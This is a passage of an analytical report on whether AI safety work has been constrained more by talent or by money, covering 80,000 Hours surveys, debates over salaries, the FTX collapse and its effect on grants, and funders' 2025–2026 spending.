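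The employer has also already found, tested and trained a recent hire. If finding a replacement takes a month of senior staff time that the organisation values at $100,000, keeping the person is worth $100,000 more than starting a search for somebody equally good. This helps explain the slow hiring and makes the survey answers a poor guide to the value of the next applicant.

Finally, a high figure may mean that the organisation had little use for more money. Suppose losing an employee would do as much harm as taking $300,000 from the best project in the field, but the employer can do only a tenth as much good with extra money as that project can. Unless the employer considers passing the money on, it will want $3 million to make up for the loss. An outside donor could still do a lot of good by giving to the other project. The survey covered only donations to the respondent's own organisation,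 so its results could not distinguish valuable staff from money that was worth little there, which is the distinction that matters most to somebody choosing between a job and earning to give.

80,000 Hours still thought a recent hire was plausibly worth more than a six-figure annual donation to the same organisation. But it told readers not to rely on the numbers when choosing a career. The numbers applied most directly to recent hires, who should probably not quit to donate to their old employer.

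### Objections at the time

Some critics accepted that AI safety needed people more than money but denied that this was true of effective altruism as a whole. One of them posted estimates for each cause on the movement's forum. Global poverty was short of about ten people and $86 million, which would take some 1,720 donors giving $50,000 each. AI was short of about 50 people but very little money, because many projects were turning away even large funders. The critic had little confidence in the figure of 50. Still, the comparison shows how good advice for somebody interested in AI could mislead somebody interested in malaria.

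Several organisations also reported the opposite of what the surveys found, a shortage of money rather than people. The co-founder of Rethink Charity, which ran a group of effective altruist projects, had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning down strong senior applicants. At The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to the world's poorest people, a staff member said a lack of money prevented new hires. Neither organisation worked on AI safety. Some survey respondents were short of money too, since the 90th percentile for funding constraint was 3 out of 4 in both 2017 and 2018. 80,000 Hours published those ratings without names, so outsiders cannot tell whether any came from safety groups.

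80,000 Hours found in 2017 that early-stage projects, which could run out of money, were the most impatient for donations. Many organisations that build the movement or raise money for other charities had been growing their budgets by more than 50% a year, but their main donors expected to increase their total giving by only 28% a year. Over five years, growth of 50% would multiply budgets by about 7.6, while growth of 28% would multiply donations by about 3.4. 80,000 Hours warned that these organisations could become short of money unless they found new donors, and that there might be no large pool of money waiting for new projects.

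Within AI safety, Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute made a more specific objection in September 2017. He thought most work on AI policy would have to wait for a few people to do what he called disentanglement research, which meant turning vague worries into questions that others could study. Until then, even extremely talented people would struggle to contribute, and institutions had little capacity to take them on. The shortage was of people who could do this early research, and more policy graduates would not have eased it.

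The slogan harmed some of the people who believed it. *The career and the community* (2019) describes talented recent graduates who took "talent-constrained" to mean that organisations needed them, but then could not find jobs and became disillusioned with the movement.

80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion over the phrase "talent gaps". It first tried to clear this up in November 2018, in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. In April 2019 it put a warning at the top of the 2015 article and both surveys, telling readers that the phrase had caused confusion and that it was much more useful to name the specific skills a problem needed. By 2020 Todd thought the organisation should probably stop using the term.

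### How well the claim fitted AI safety

Funders' decisions are better evidence about AI safety than leaders' estimates of what a colleague was worth. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars to give, but it stopped at about $1 million because it thought that would cover the remaining good proposals. More money would not have funded any more proposals that met its bar, while another researcher with a strong proposal would probably have received a grant. But this was one funder's judgement of one round of proposals, and a donor with a lower bar would have found more to fund.

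The situation looked similar five years later. DeepMind, OpenAI and some nonprofits had money to hire safety researchers, and universities had more jobs in the field. Todd said that anyone above a certain level of skill could usually find a job. He added that a motivated person can often get funding from a government, a university or another foundation, so new researchers depend less on the movement's own donors. This supports his claim about researchers who were ready to work, but it doesn't show how much people just below that level could have contributed after some training, or whether employers had set the level in the right place.

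Todd was largely right about AI safety's shortage of experienced researchers who could choose good questions without much supervision. In 2016, a strong mathematician choosing between finance and a doctorate in machine learning had good reason to choose the doctorate if she was interested in safety and likely to be good at the research. A bright, committed graduate with no research experience could not draw the same conclusion. By 2020, Todd thought such people might find it a little harder to get a job than they would have in 2016.

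## Why do organisations report a shortage of people and still reject most applicants?

The safety nonprofit METR was short of people in 2026 even though it offered high salaries. Its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job listing from March, gives a range of $285,548 to $503,116 a year. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, told Business Insider that people, not money, were the main limit on its work, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report. METR had 35 staff when Business Insider visited its office in July 2026. It wanted to be many times larger and could already raise the money it needed.

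METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" as well as donors for its recent hires, who included researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. The report and the press interview about a shortage are compatible if METR could hire well but much more slowly than it wanted to grow. They also had different audiences. Donors like to hear that their money has led to hires, while talking about a shortage in the press may attract applicants.

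Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek's own research for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, yet many also leave places unfilled. If every programme accepted exactly 3%, the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected to finish in 2026 would imply roughly 75,000 applications. The real number is probably lower because some programmes are easier to get into, and it would count many people more than once. If each person applied to five programmes, about 15% of applicants would get a place.

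Low acceptance rates are normal even when employers badly want to hire. 80,000 Hours points out that a typical hiring process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so an organisation three times as keen to hire as average would still accept only 3–30%.

### Six meanings of "talent-constrained"

Sometimes an employer calls itself talent-constrained because hardly anyone applies. A government post might require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, a law degree and a home in Washington, and very few people who meet all four requirements may want it.

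When organisations report a shortage, it is more often because almost no applicants meet their standard than because few people apply. Effective Altruism Concepts describes a hypothetical organisation with ten staff and $5 million a year that has spent a year looking for new people and found nobody suitable. A second hypothetical organisation of the same size has suitable applicants but can't afford to hire them, because it has under $1 million a year. The first organisation sets its own standard, so an outsider can't tell from the vacancy whether the applicants were weak or the standard was too high.

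Organisations may be short of people with one particular skill, such as information security, and an excellent interpretability researcher would not fill that gap. Zurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, though very few programmes train people for that work.

An organisation can also have good candidates but nobody to manage or train them. *Talent vs funding constraints* lists "organizational capacity, infrastructure, and management" among the things that are really scarce. If a team's only manager already supervises eight people, the team may not be able to take on a ninth, even a very capable one.

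Low pay can produce the same vacancies. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* describes organisations that wanted outstanding executives for bottom-of-market pay. Its example of an outside professional is a neurosurgeon who can earn over $1 million, for whom even a $200,000 salary would be an enormous cut. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* would not count such organisations as talent-constrained, because it limits the term to those that struggle to hire "despite offering competitive compensation".

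Under the last meaning, which 80,000 Hours sometimes used, an organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by doing so than by earning to give. This depends on what candidates could earn elsewhere. If a job produces $150,000 of value a year after salary, a candidate who could otherwise donate $30,000 a year would contribute more by taking it, but a trader who could donate $400,000 a year would contribute more by donating. An organisation could therefore become less talent-constrained because its candidates could earn more elsewhere, even if its vacancies and its work stayed the same.

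People can agree on the facts about an organisation and still disagree about what it is short of. Suppose a nonprofit advertises five research jobs at $180,000 and gets 400 applications. Six applicants meet its standard, but four of them take jobs at AI companies for twice the money. The nonprofit's only manager has time to supervise one newcomer, so it hires one of the remaining two. The director says the organisation is talent-constrained, since four of its five posts are empty. An economist says it has a pay problem. The manager thinks both are wrong, because she could have supervised only one person even if all six had accepted. A donor who heard only the director might pay for a recruitment campaign, and the nonprofit would then reject more applicants because it still couldn't supervise them.

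### The nine misconceptions

80,000 Hours tried to sort out some of this in its 2018 article on talent gaps, which lists nine misconceptions. According to the article, people wrongly assumed that:

- fields lack talented people in general, when they lack people with specific skills
- a constraint is all or nothing
- an organisation must be short of either people or money
- every cause has the same shortage
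- the jobs in question are all at effective altruist nonprofits
- an organisation that values its recent hires highly must have hiring as its top priority
- a shortage makes it easy to get a job
- higher salaries will always fix it
- shortages last

The assumption that a shortage makes jobs easy to get probably did applicants the most harm. A shortage often exists because few people have the required combination of skills, so it can be evidence that most people can't easily help. 80,000 Hours also objected that the phrase "talent gap" made people who failed to get these jobs sound untalented, when they might be extremely good at something else.

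It matters more to donors that an organisation can be short of both people and money, or of neither. In the 2018 survey of leaders, several organisations reported that they were short of neither. They may have lacked good management or a clearer plan. An organisation can be short of both if, for example, it has a simple programme that would work at any size but needs expensive staff with a rare skill.

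Shortages can change within a couple of years. By 2018, some posts that had recently been hard to fill attracted so many good applicants that employers couldn't choose between the best of them. Organisations usually describe their needs for the next year or so, but someone who spends years building a skill should consider the next 5 to 20 years.

### Why not pay more?

People in the field have long raised the economist's objection to claims of a talent shortage. Naik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, asked why an employer that would give up a large sum to get a star doesn't offer the star that money. He considered several explanations. The employer may have no spare cash, though he wouldn't call that a talent constraint. The right people may not exist, or may be people who would and should work for little because they believe in the cause. Large pay gaps may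 hurt morale. Employers and donors may also irrationally dislike high salaries.

Naik didn't find it very convincing that suitable people were too rare, because people decide whether to apply partly from what they know about pay. An employer who wants stars should say publicly that it will pay for them. METR now does this in another job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, which offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and possibly much more for exceptional and very experienced researchers.

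METR's continuing shortage is evidence that low salaries don't explain everything, but its pay may be too low for some candidates. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI companies. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that pay was close to company levels but didn't include shares. A researcher who could get a similar salary plus valuable shares elsewhere would lose a lot of money by joining METR. So whether METR is talent-constrained under the "competitive compensation" definition depends on whether shares count, and for many AI company staff they clearly should.

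Paying one newcomer more can be very expensive if existing staff must get the same. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an employer that has ten equally paid staff and raises everybody's salary by 10% to attract an eleventh. If the salary was $100,000 before the raise, the newcomer costs $110,000 and the existing staff together cost another $100,000, so the hire costs $210,000 in total. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* reports that about a third of respondents to the 2017 leaders' survey mentioned this kind of problem.

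Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had thought about the question for the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointed out in reply to Naik that high salaries would spread even if nobody cared about fairness. A salary falls between the least the worker would accept and the most the employer would pay. Once other candidates know that an organisation has paid a very high salary, they can bargain for something similar.

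Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that in his experience morale mattered most, followed by resistance to high pay and then a real lack of suitable people. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, agreed. He admitted repeatedly resisting higher salaries and said his board had been right to be less timid in two cases. He now worried that donors in effective altruism preferred "martyr-ish" pay. The two men thus conceded a good part of Naik's objection, since the attitudes of the institute and its donors to pay caused at least some of its difficulty.

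Money is less useful for hiring when the job requires an interest in an unusual problem. One reader asked whether the mathematician Terence Tao would join the institute for $10 million a year. Muehlhauser replied that a researcher without that interest would work on whatever suited their curiosity or career. He knew of no star mathematician who wanted to work on the problem but was holding out for a high salary.

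Low pay isn't necessarily a good way to find committed people. One leader surveyed in 2017 thought higher salaries would do little, because the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* replies that low pay particularly deters experienced people, who can usually earn more elsewhere, are more likely to have children and mortgages, and probably care less about joining an elite group with a mission. Low salaries may therefore select for youth at least as much as for altruism, which is a serious drawback for an organisation that can't find senior people.

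*Considerations on Compensation* expects high salaries to widen the pool of applicants but warns that some might only pretend to share the mission. The essayist Gwern, in another reply to Naik, thought the real shortage was of people whose talent an employer could reliably recognise. Higher pay attracts more candidates without making it easier to tell which ones are good, and employers who fear a harmful hire will reject many people who would have done well.

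Carl Shulman noted that law firms and consultancies deal with this by raising pay steeply for those who prove themselves and letting many others go. That seems harder for an organisation of 35 people, which has few senior posts to offer and little management time for staff who will leave.

The objections to raising pay are good reasons to doubt that money would fix everything, but they don't rule out that it would help. Someone who recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said it had more trouble finding excellent mathematicians than raising funds, but that more money would still have made hiring much easier.

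### What field leaders said in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed its attendees. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them, and reported broad agreement that "talent, not funding" was the binding constraint on AI safety.

The statement about talent came from a summary of memos that attendees wrote for the meeting. The write-up doesn't specify how many memos made the point or what kind of talent they meant. The published survey questions didn't cover it. They were about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the arrival of human-level AI, and which risks and fields deserved more resources. The statement is useful evidence that the view was common among people at the Summit, but it is not the result of a vote by 59 leaders.

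Critics doubted that the attendees represented the field. One thought the organisers had chosen people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, which he guessed made up about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another listed five groups that care about existential risk but don't share those ideas, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of the five had been decently represented. The critic had expected this, and objected more to calling everyone there an AI safety leader when their seniority varied widely. The organisers accepted that there was some selection but said many people had probably filled in the survey before they read the memos.

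Selection could also affect how Summit attendees see funding, although neither critic was arguing about money. People who lead established organisations have usually already found funding, while someone whose project closed for lack of a grant is less likely to attend.

The survey also gives little evidence that leaders wanted more people of every kind. Only 15% put technical safety research among the fields that most needed significantly more resources, placing it tenth out of 14, while advocacy and policy came near the top. One respondent thought it much more important to bring in experienced people who could found and lead organisations than to recruit more juniors, and said that most fellowships served as internship programmes for AI companies.

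### Which shortages have good evidence

Drawing on about three years of writing about hiring, Zurek reaches a similar conclusion about junior researchers. Fellowships produce many of them, but organisations struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise others. Operations and field-building posts are also hard to fill, and grantmaking teams are short of staff.

There is much less evidence elsewhere. Unpublished data suggests that policy organisations need experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge, but hardly any of these organisations publish their needs. Zurek believes the field lacks leaders, but she bases this on intuition and a few anecdotes, and she found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. She had been around the field for only four months when she published the review, and she warns that much of her material comes from MATS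 and from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. MATS trains researchers, so it knows an unusual amount about hiring, but it also has a reason to emphasise needs that training can meet.

Zurek also found little information about what fellows do afterwards. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. A count across several programmes gives a similar figure, though its author doubts its reliability. If 80% of 2026's fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year, and if half stayed, it would gain at least 1,000. Organisations that need people who can work with little supervision may still not hire them.

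### What applicants see

One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Recruiters' and applicants' estimates of the time spent on each candidate range from 30 seconds to five minutes. At those speeds, 670 applications would take about 6 to 56 hours. Some applications are written by AI, and one recruiter met candidates who couldn't talk about the experience on their own CVs.

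Zurek notes that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, scores and ability both follow a bell curve, and a fellowship accepts the top 3% of scorers. Those it accepts will be far better than the average applicant, but they will include only about 20% of the applicants who are in the top 3% by ability. Doubling the number of places would raise that share only to about 32%. A rejection from a programme this selective is therefore weak evidence about whether someone is good enough.

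Some adverts make selection even harder. Interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety revealed job descriptions that combined several different jobs and used titles that a specialist from another industry wouldn't recognise. One recruiter was told to look for "taste" and "judgment" without a definition of either. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 eventually felt unable to keep trying, and five focused on independent projects.

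These people had volunteered to talk about a difficult career change, so they may have had worse experiences than most. Employers also had reasons for caution. One found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background excelled. This is a good reason to test people on real work, but the tests can take up a lot of time for the applicants who aren't hired. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, the 499 who don't get it spend 1,996 hours between them.

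Zurek suggests that fellowships tell strong candidates when they met the standard and missed out only because a mentor had no room. A candidate who was good enough for MATS but didn't suit any of its mentors that year would then at least know to apply again. Programmes could also list similar openings in their rejection emails, or give interviews automatically to candidates whom another programme narrowly rejected.

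## What did the rise and fall of FTX money do to AI safety?

The belief that effective altruism had more money than people able to use it peaked in 2021. In 2023, one of the main funders of small AI safety projects was publicly asking for donations.

### The surplus of 2021

In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism's causes, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015. He thought the total could easily be off by $10 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of the total. Another $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that hadn't existed in 2015 and whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he would give away most of his fortune. On these figures, committed money had grown about 37% a year, while the number of active members, about 7,400, was growing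 10–20% a year. Donors were giving away only about 1% of the money each year.

Todd illustrated the imbalance with numbers he called "semi-made-up". He supposed that donors employ 30% of members at $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Sustainable yearly spending | $200 million | $1,000 million |
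| Cost of employing 30% of members | $75 million | $225 million |
| Left over each year | $125 million | $775 million |

These figures cover every cause. Todd's impression was that funding for longtermist work (work on humanity's long-run future) had grown faster than funding for global health. Longtermist funders pay for much of AI safety.

He concluded that the movement most needed people who could think of large projects, run them, or assess them for a funder. He would typically have preferred one more such person to a donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. He urged people already earning to give to consider switching. In an October talk, *The growth of effective altruism* (2021), he called for more ambition. But he warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and he thought a crash in technology stocks and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely in the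 short term.

Funders could also afford better pay. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, aimed for stipends about 30% below what researchers could earn in industry. He wanted them high enough to keep talented people from taking industry jobs instead, but low enough not to attract people who mainly wanted money without supervision.

### The FTX Future Fund

FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund in late February 2022. It planned to give $100 million that year, which would put its giving at a similar level to Open Philanthropy's, according to *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022). Beckstead and colleagues' *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022) reports that the fund had passed that target by the end of June, with 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received 76 of them but only $20 million, or 15% of the money.

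Most of the AI grants came through an experiment called regranting. The fund gave more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, hoping they would know of good projects its staff had missed. These regrantors recommended grants, and staff checked them mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants. By June, more than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

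Regrantors made 60 of the AI grants, worth $11 million in total. One was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit that was building a research assistant. Others went to more than 20 promising university students, who received $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. So the fund was paying newcomers to enter the field as well as supporting people already in it.

The fund, the richest new funder in the movement's history, held an open call that drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks. It funded 4% of them, although applications squarely within its priorities succeeded much more often. The call produced fewer new founders than the staff had hoped.

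FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing, writing in their resignation letter that there appeared to be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022).

People who had already been paid worried that they would have to return the money. Under US bankruptcy law, a court could order recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before the filing, or since about 13 August 2022. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who didn't. One student told Reuters about trying to return more than $150,000. About a dozen other recipients, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million, had contacted the lawyer Mark Felger. By April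 none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait, according to Kitco's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023).

The deadline for FTX to sue grantees passed in November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains. For the two years before that, a researcher living on an FTX grant couldn't be sure that the money was safe to spend. Even after the deadline, recipients whom FTX had already sued, or who had agreed to extend the deadline, could still face claims. A grantee in New Zealand thought that local law might leave him exposed for six years.

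### The squeeze of 2023–2024

Open Philanthropy now had more projects to choose from. It also had less money, because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen sharply. In November 2022 it paused most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI. It invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had lost their funding, but said it would judge them by its usual standard and expected that standard to rise.

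Open Philanthropy staff set the new bar by roughly ranking nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, comparing pairs of grants and choosing which they would make if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers and considered how much it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. About 40% of the money would have qualified outright under the new bar, or about 70% including grants that now qualified only under certain conditions. Open Philanthropy's best guess was 55%. It stressed that the grants making up the other 45% had not been bad. It still expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their funder.

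The Long-Term Future Fund had far less money in reserve. Its applications averaged 35 a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). At the end of 2022, the fund raised its bar to a level that would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the new bar. The table compares the 16 months to April 2023 with the following 11, using figures from the 2023 report and from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

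| | January 2022 – April 2023 | May 2023 – March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants recommended, per month | $0.81 million | $0.57 million |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Share accepted after initial screening | 50.0% | 23.7% |

A flood of poor applications could explain a fall in the second row, but it is less likely to explain one in the third row, which excludes applications that managers rejected at first glance. Lawrence Chan, who assessed AI safety proposals for the fund in 2023, wanted to support a third to a half of those he had looked at, far more than the fund could afford.

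In the fund's public appeal that summer, Linch Zhang (2023) calculated that it needed $6.2 million over six months and could expect $2.1 million. Much of the demand came from people who had just finished MATS and wanted to continue their research. Habryka considered their applications better than usual, and the applicants couldn't wait long for an answer. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, which Open Philanthropy's matching increased to $3.3 million, and Zhang no longer considered it very short of money. By the following spring its bar for grants was back to roughly the level of early 2023.

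The shortage of money affected independent researchers most directly, since many of them relied on successive six-month grants. Habryka wondered whether to cut stipends so that the Long-Term Future Fund could survive future shocks, even if that meant losing talented people. In November 2023 the fund published fictionalised versions of the most promising applications it had refused for lack of money. *The grant decision boundary*, a later list from the fund, includes both applications it narrowly rejected and applications it narrowly accepted. One of them is for a six-month stipend for independent safety research on detecting deception.

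It is hard to say how much research the field lost. The fund gave Logan Smith, an independent researcher, $40,000 every six months for two years. He and his collaborators used sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside a language model, and Zhang counted this line of work among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. But Anthropic published similar research around the same time, and a senior figure in the field told Zhang that Anthropic's version was much more valuable. If that is right, some of the work that small grants paid for would have happened anyway.

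### Annual totals

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* adds up grants from the main philanthropic funders. It leaves out work on problems such as privacy and fairness. It also collects other people's earlier estimates, which cover slightly different things.

| Year | Estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | All AI safety spending |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists |
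| 2022 | About $117 million | Four main funders |

The 2022 figure is the sum of McAleese's estimates of $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the Future Fund up to August, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. On these estimates, the Future Fund supplied about a quarter of the year's philanthropic money in roughly half a year. The total counts perhaps $2 million twice, because Open Philanthropy supported the Long-Term Future Fund, and some of the Future Fund's grants may never have reached their recipients. For 2023, McAleese estimated a further $45 million from other sources, mostly for safety teams at AI companies.

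McAleese later extended the series to 2024 and found that funding grew by an average of about $13 million a year from 2014. Since it started from very little, that implies roughly $130 million in 2024. This is only a rough guide, because the first version gave the same average. Philanthropic funding probably stopped growing quickly for a couple of years but didn't collapse. The field kept growing, so the same money had to support more people.

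### Were only small grantees short of money?

There is good evidence that the best-known organisations came through the collapse fairly well. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy promised to honour its existing commitments even during the pause, and to provide whatever its core grantees needed to avoid serious disruption. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI safety projects about $13 million in its first round of 2023, nearly twice its total for all of 2022. Recipients included Redwood Research and ARC Evals, which later became METR.

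The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage had causes besides FTX. In 2023 the fund and Open Philanthropy decided to become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy's regular grants had been a large part of the fund's income, and it replaced them with a temporary offer to match other donations two to one. This change was part of the reason small applicants experienced a crisis.

Open Philanthropy's higher bar also applied to organisations. Its median AI safety grant was $265,000, compared with $23,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, so most of the spending it re-examined had gone to organisations. In some cases staff ranked the first million dollars of a grant well above the next million. An established nonprofit could therefore keep its core budget but lose the money for expansion, which might have paid for jobs for newcomers. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work,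 and the well-known Machine Intelligence Research Institute was among the organisations affected.

The funding shortage was most severe for individuals and new projects, while larger organisations mainly had less room to grow. In 2023, an experienced researcher at a well-funded nonprofit might not have noticed the shortage, but it could have been a recent MATS graduate's main problem.

### Why the diagnosis changed so fast

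FTX's collapse in November 2022 barely changed the number of people able to do useful AI safety research by the end of that year, but it reduced the money available to fund them. People who had been looking for ways to spend money were now deciding which good projects to drop. Money had become the binding constraint, as it is for the fellowship that has 20 mentors but money for only 60 fellows.

Todd's 2021 arithmetic would still have shown a surplus of money after the loss of FTX. McAleese put Moskovitz's fortune at just over $12 billion in 2023. If Moskovitz still intended to give away 90% of it, and the smaller donors on Todd's list were as rich as before, about $18 billion remained. Spending 2% of that a year would provide about $360 million, while employing 30% of 7,400 members would cost $222 million. The surplus would be about $136 million a year, slightly more than in 2015, when Todd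 first argued that people were scarcer than money.

The calculation is wrong because applicants can spend only what funders choose to release that year, not a donor's total wealth. Open Philanthropy was deliberately holding some money back. Under its new funding bar, longtermist spending could roughly double before it would be on course to use up the available capital within about 20 years. Holding money back may have been wise, since better projects could appear later, but it also meant that the field could run short of a few million dollars despite having billions behind it.

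A small donor who had followed the 2021 advice to give up earning to give would have missed an unusually good opportunity. In August 2023, a $30,000 donation to the Long-Term Future Fund brought in another $60,000 from Open Philanthropy, enough to pay an independent researcher such as Smith for a year. The fund had helped create the demand for its grants in June 2022, when people seemed scarcer than money, by giving MATS $316,000 to train new researchers. A year later, it was struggling to pay for MATS graduates to continue their work.

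## Does the new wealth from AI company shares end the shortage of money?

In the summer of 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was asking the public for a few million dollars. Three years later, Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in a single year with Moskovitz and Tuna's money, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* by Muehlhauser (2026), who makes AI grants there. Other funders were also growing quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public, after its founders and about half its staff had promised to give away stock.

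### What funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who want grants or want to donate, collects estimates for each funder. The figures below date from mid-2026, and many are the compiler's best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Staff forecast |
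| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Guess from its plans for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of its planned range |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
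| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4 million | Plan to grow tenfold |
| Total | about $540 million | about $1.8 billion | |

Some dollars are counted twice because these funders also give to each other, but the compiler doubts that this changes the overall picture. Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only the grants it has published. Longview's giving is also hard to check from outside. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview sends reports on its private AI fund directly to donors, partly so it can support confidential projects.

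The OpenAI Foundation's money is the hardest to classify. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI (Bradley Olson, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Axios, 2026). It has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", but when it made its first grants under its new name, it had not said how fast it would spend the money (*OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits*, Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). It then announced $100 million for life sciences, and later set out its resilience programme, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs and describes in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and what OpenAI calls AI model safety, which covers independent testing, industry standards and basic research on avoiding or detecting safety problems. If those four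 areas shared the $250 million equally, AI model safety would get about $60 million.

Without the OpenAI Foundation, the total would still nearly triple in a year. At $200,000 per researcher-year, $1.8 billion would pay for 9,000 people for a year, while the whole field probably has a few thousand, many of them employed by AI companies. Some of the money goes to compute or covers several years of work, so this comparison exaggerates the surplus. Even so, a general shortage of money seems unlikely, which fits what leaders at the February 2026 Summit said about talent.

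### Why Coefficient Giving asked for other donors

In October 2025, shortly before it expected to more than double its own spending, Coefficient Giving called for other donors to fund AI safety. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* claims that the foundation can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Good Ventures' average grant is presumably much better than its marginal ones.

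Part of the difference comes from limits that grantees set themselves. Many policy groups want most of their income to come from elsewhere, so that nobody can dismiss them as one couple's project. Suppose a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures. Each dollar it raises from someone else then lets it accept another from Good Ventures. Suppose too that a dollar spent by this group does v times as much good as a dollar in a marginal grant. The outside donor's dollar adds v, and it also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth v. The total gain is:

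v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

A group 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant gives the outside donor a multiple of 2, and a group three times as good gives a multiple of 5. If the group is no better than the marginal grant, the multiple is 1, so this kind of matching can't improve a mediocre grant.

Coefficient also said that Good Ventures was badly placed to support some work. For example, conservative policy groups benefit from visibly conservative donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from European donors. Coefficient admitted that it had been slow to expand its funding of technical research, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small pooled fund, had been paying for some of that research in the meantime.

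Coefficient's remaining argument was that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, several times the roughly $130 million that McAleese's series suggests for 2024, so Coefficient was probably counting much more broadly. The comparison is also weak evidence of a shortage, because the climate field can build things at a scale that AI safety can't yet.

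The multiple is Coefficient's own judgement, published while it was looking for clients for its advisory service. But it also implies that Coefficient's last dollar does a fifth as much good as someone else's, an admission few charities make. The claim was still plausible in May 2026, when a commenter who had assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked Muehlhauser why METR, MATS and three other respected organisations could each still use another $10 million. He answered that such groups may be seeking other funders, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's, or may have further uses for money that fall below Coefficient's funding bar. Some were waiting for Coefficient's staff to look at them, so they were short of money even though Coefficient wasn't.

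### From Anthropic shares to AI safety grants

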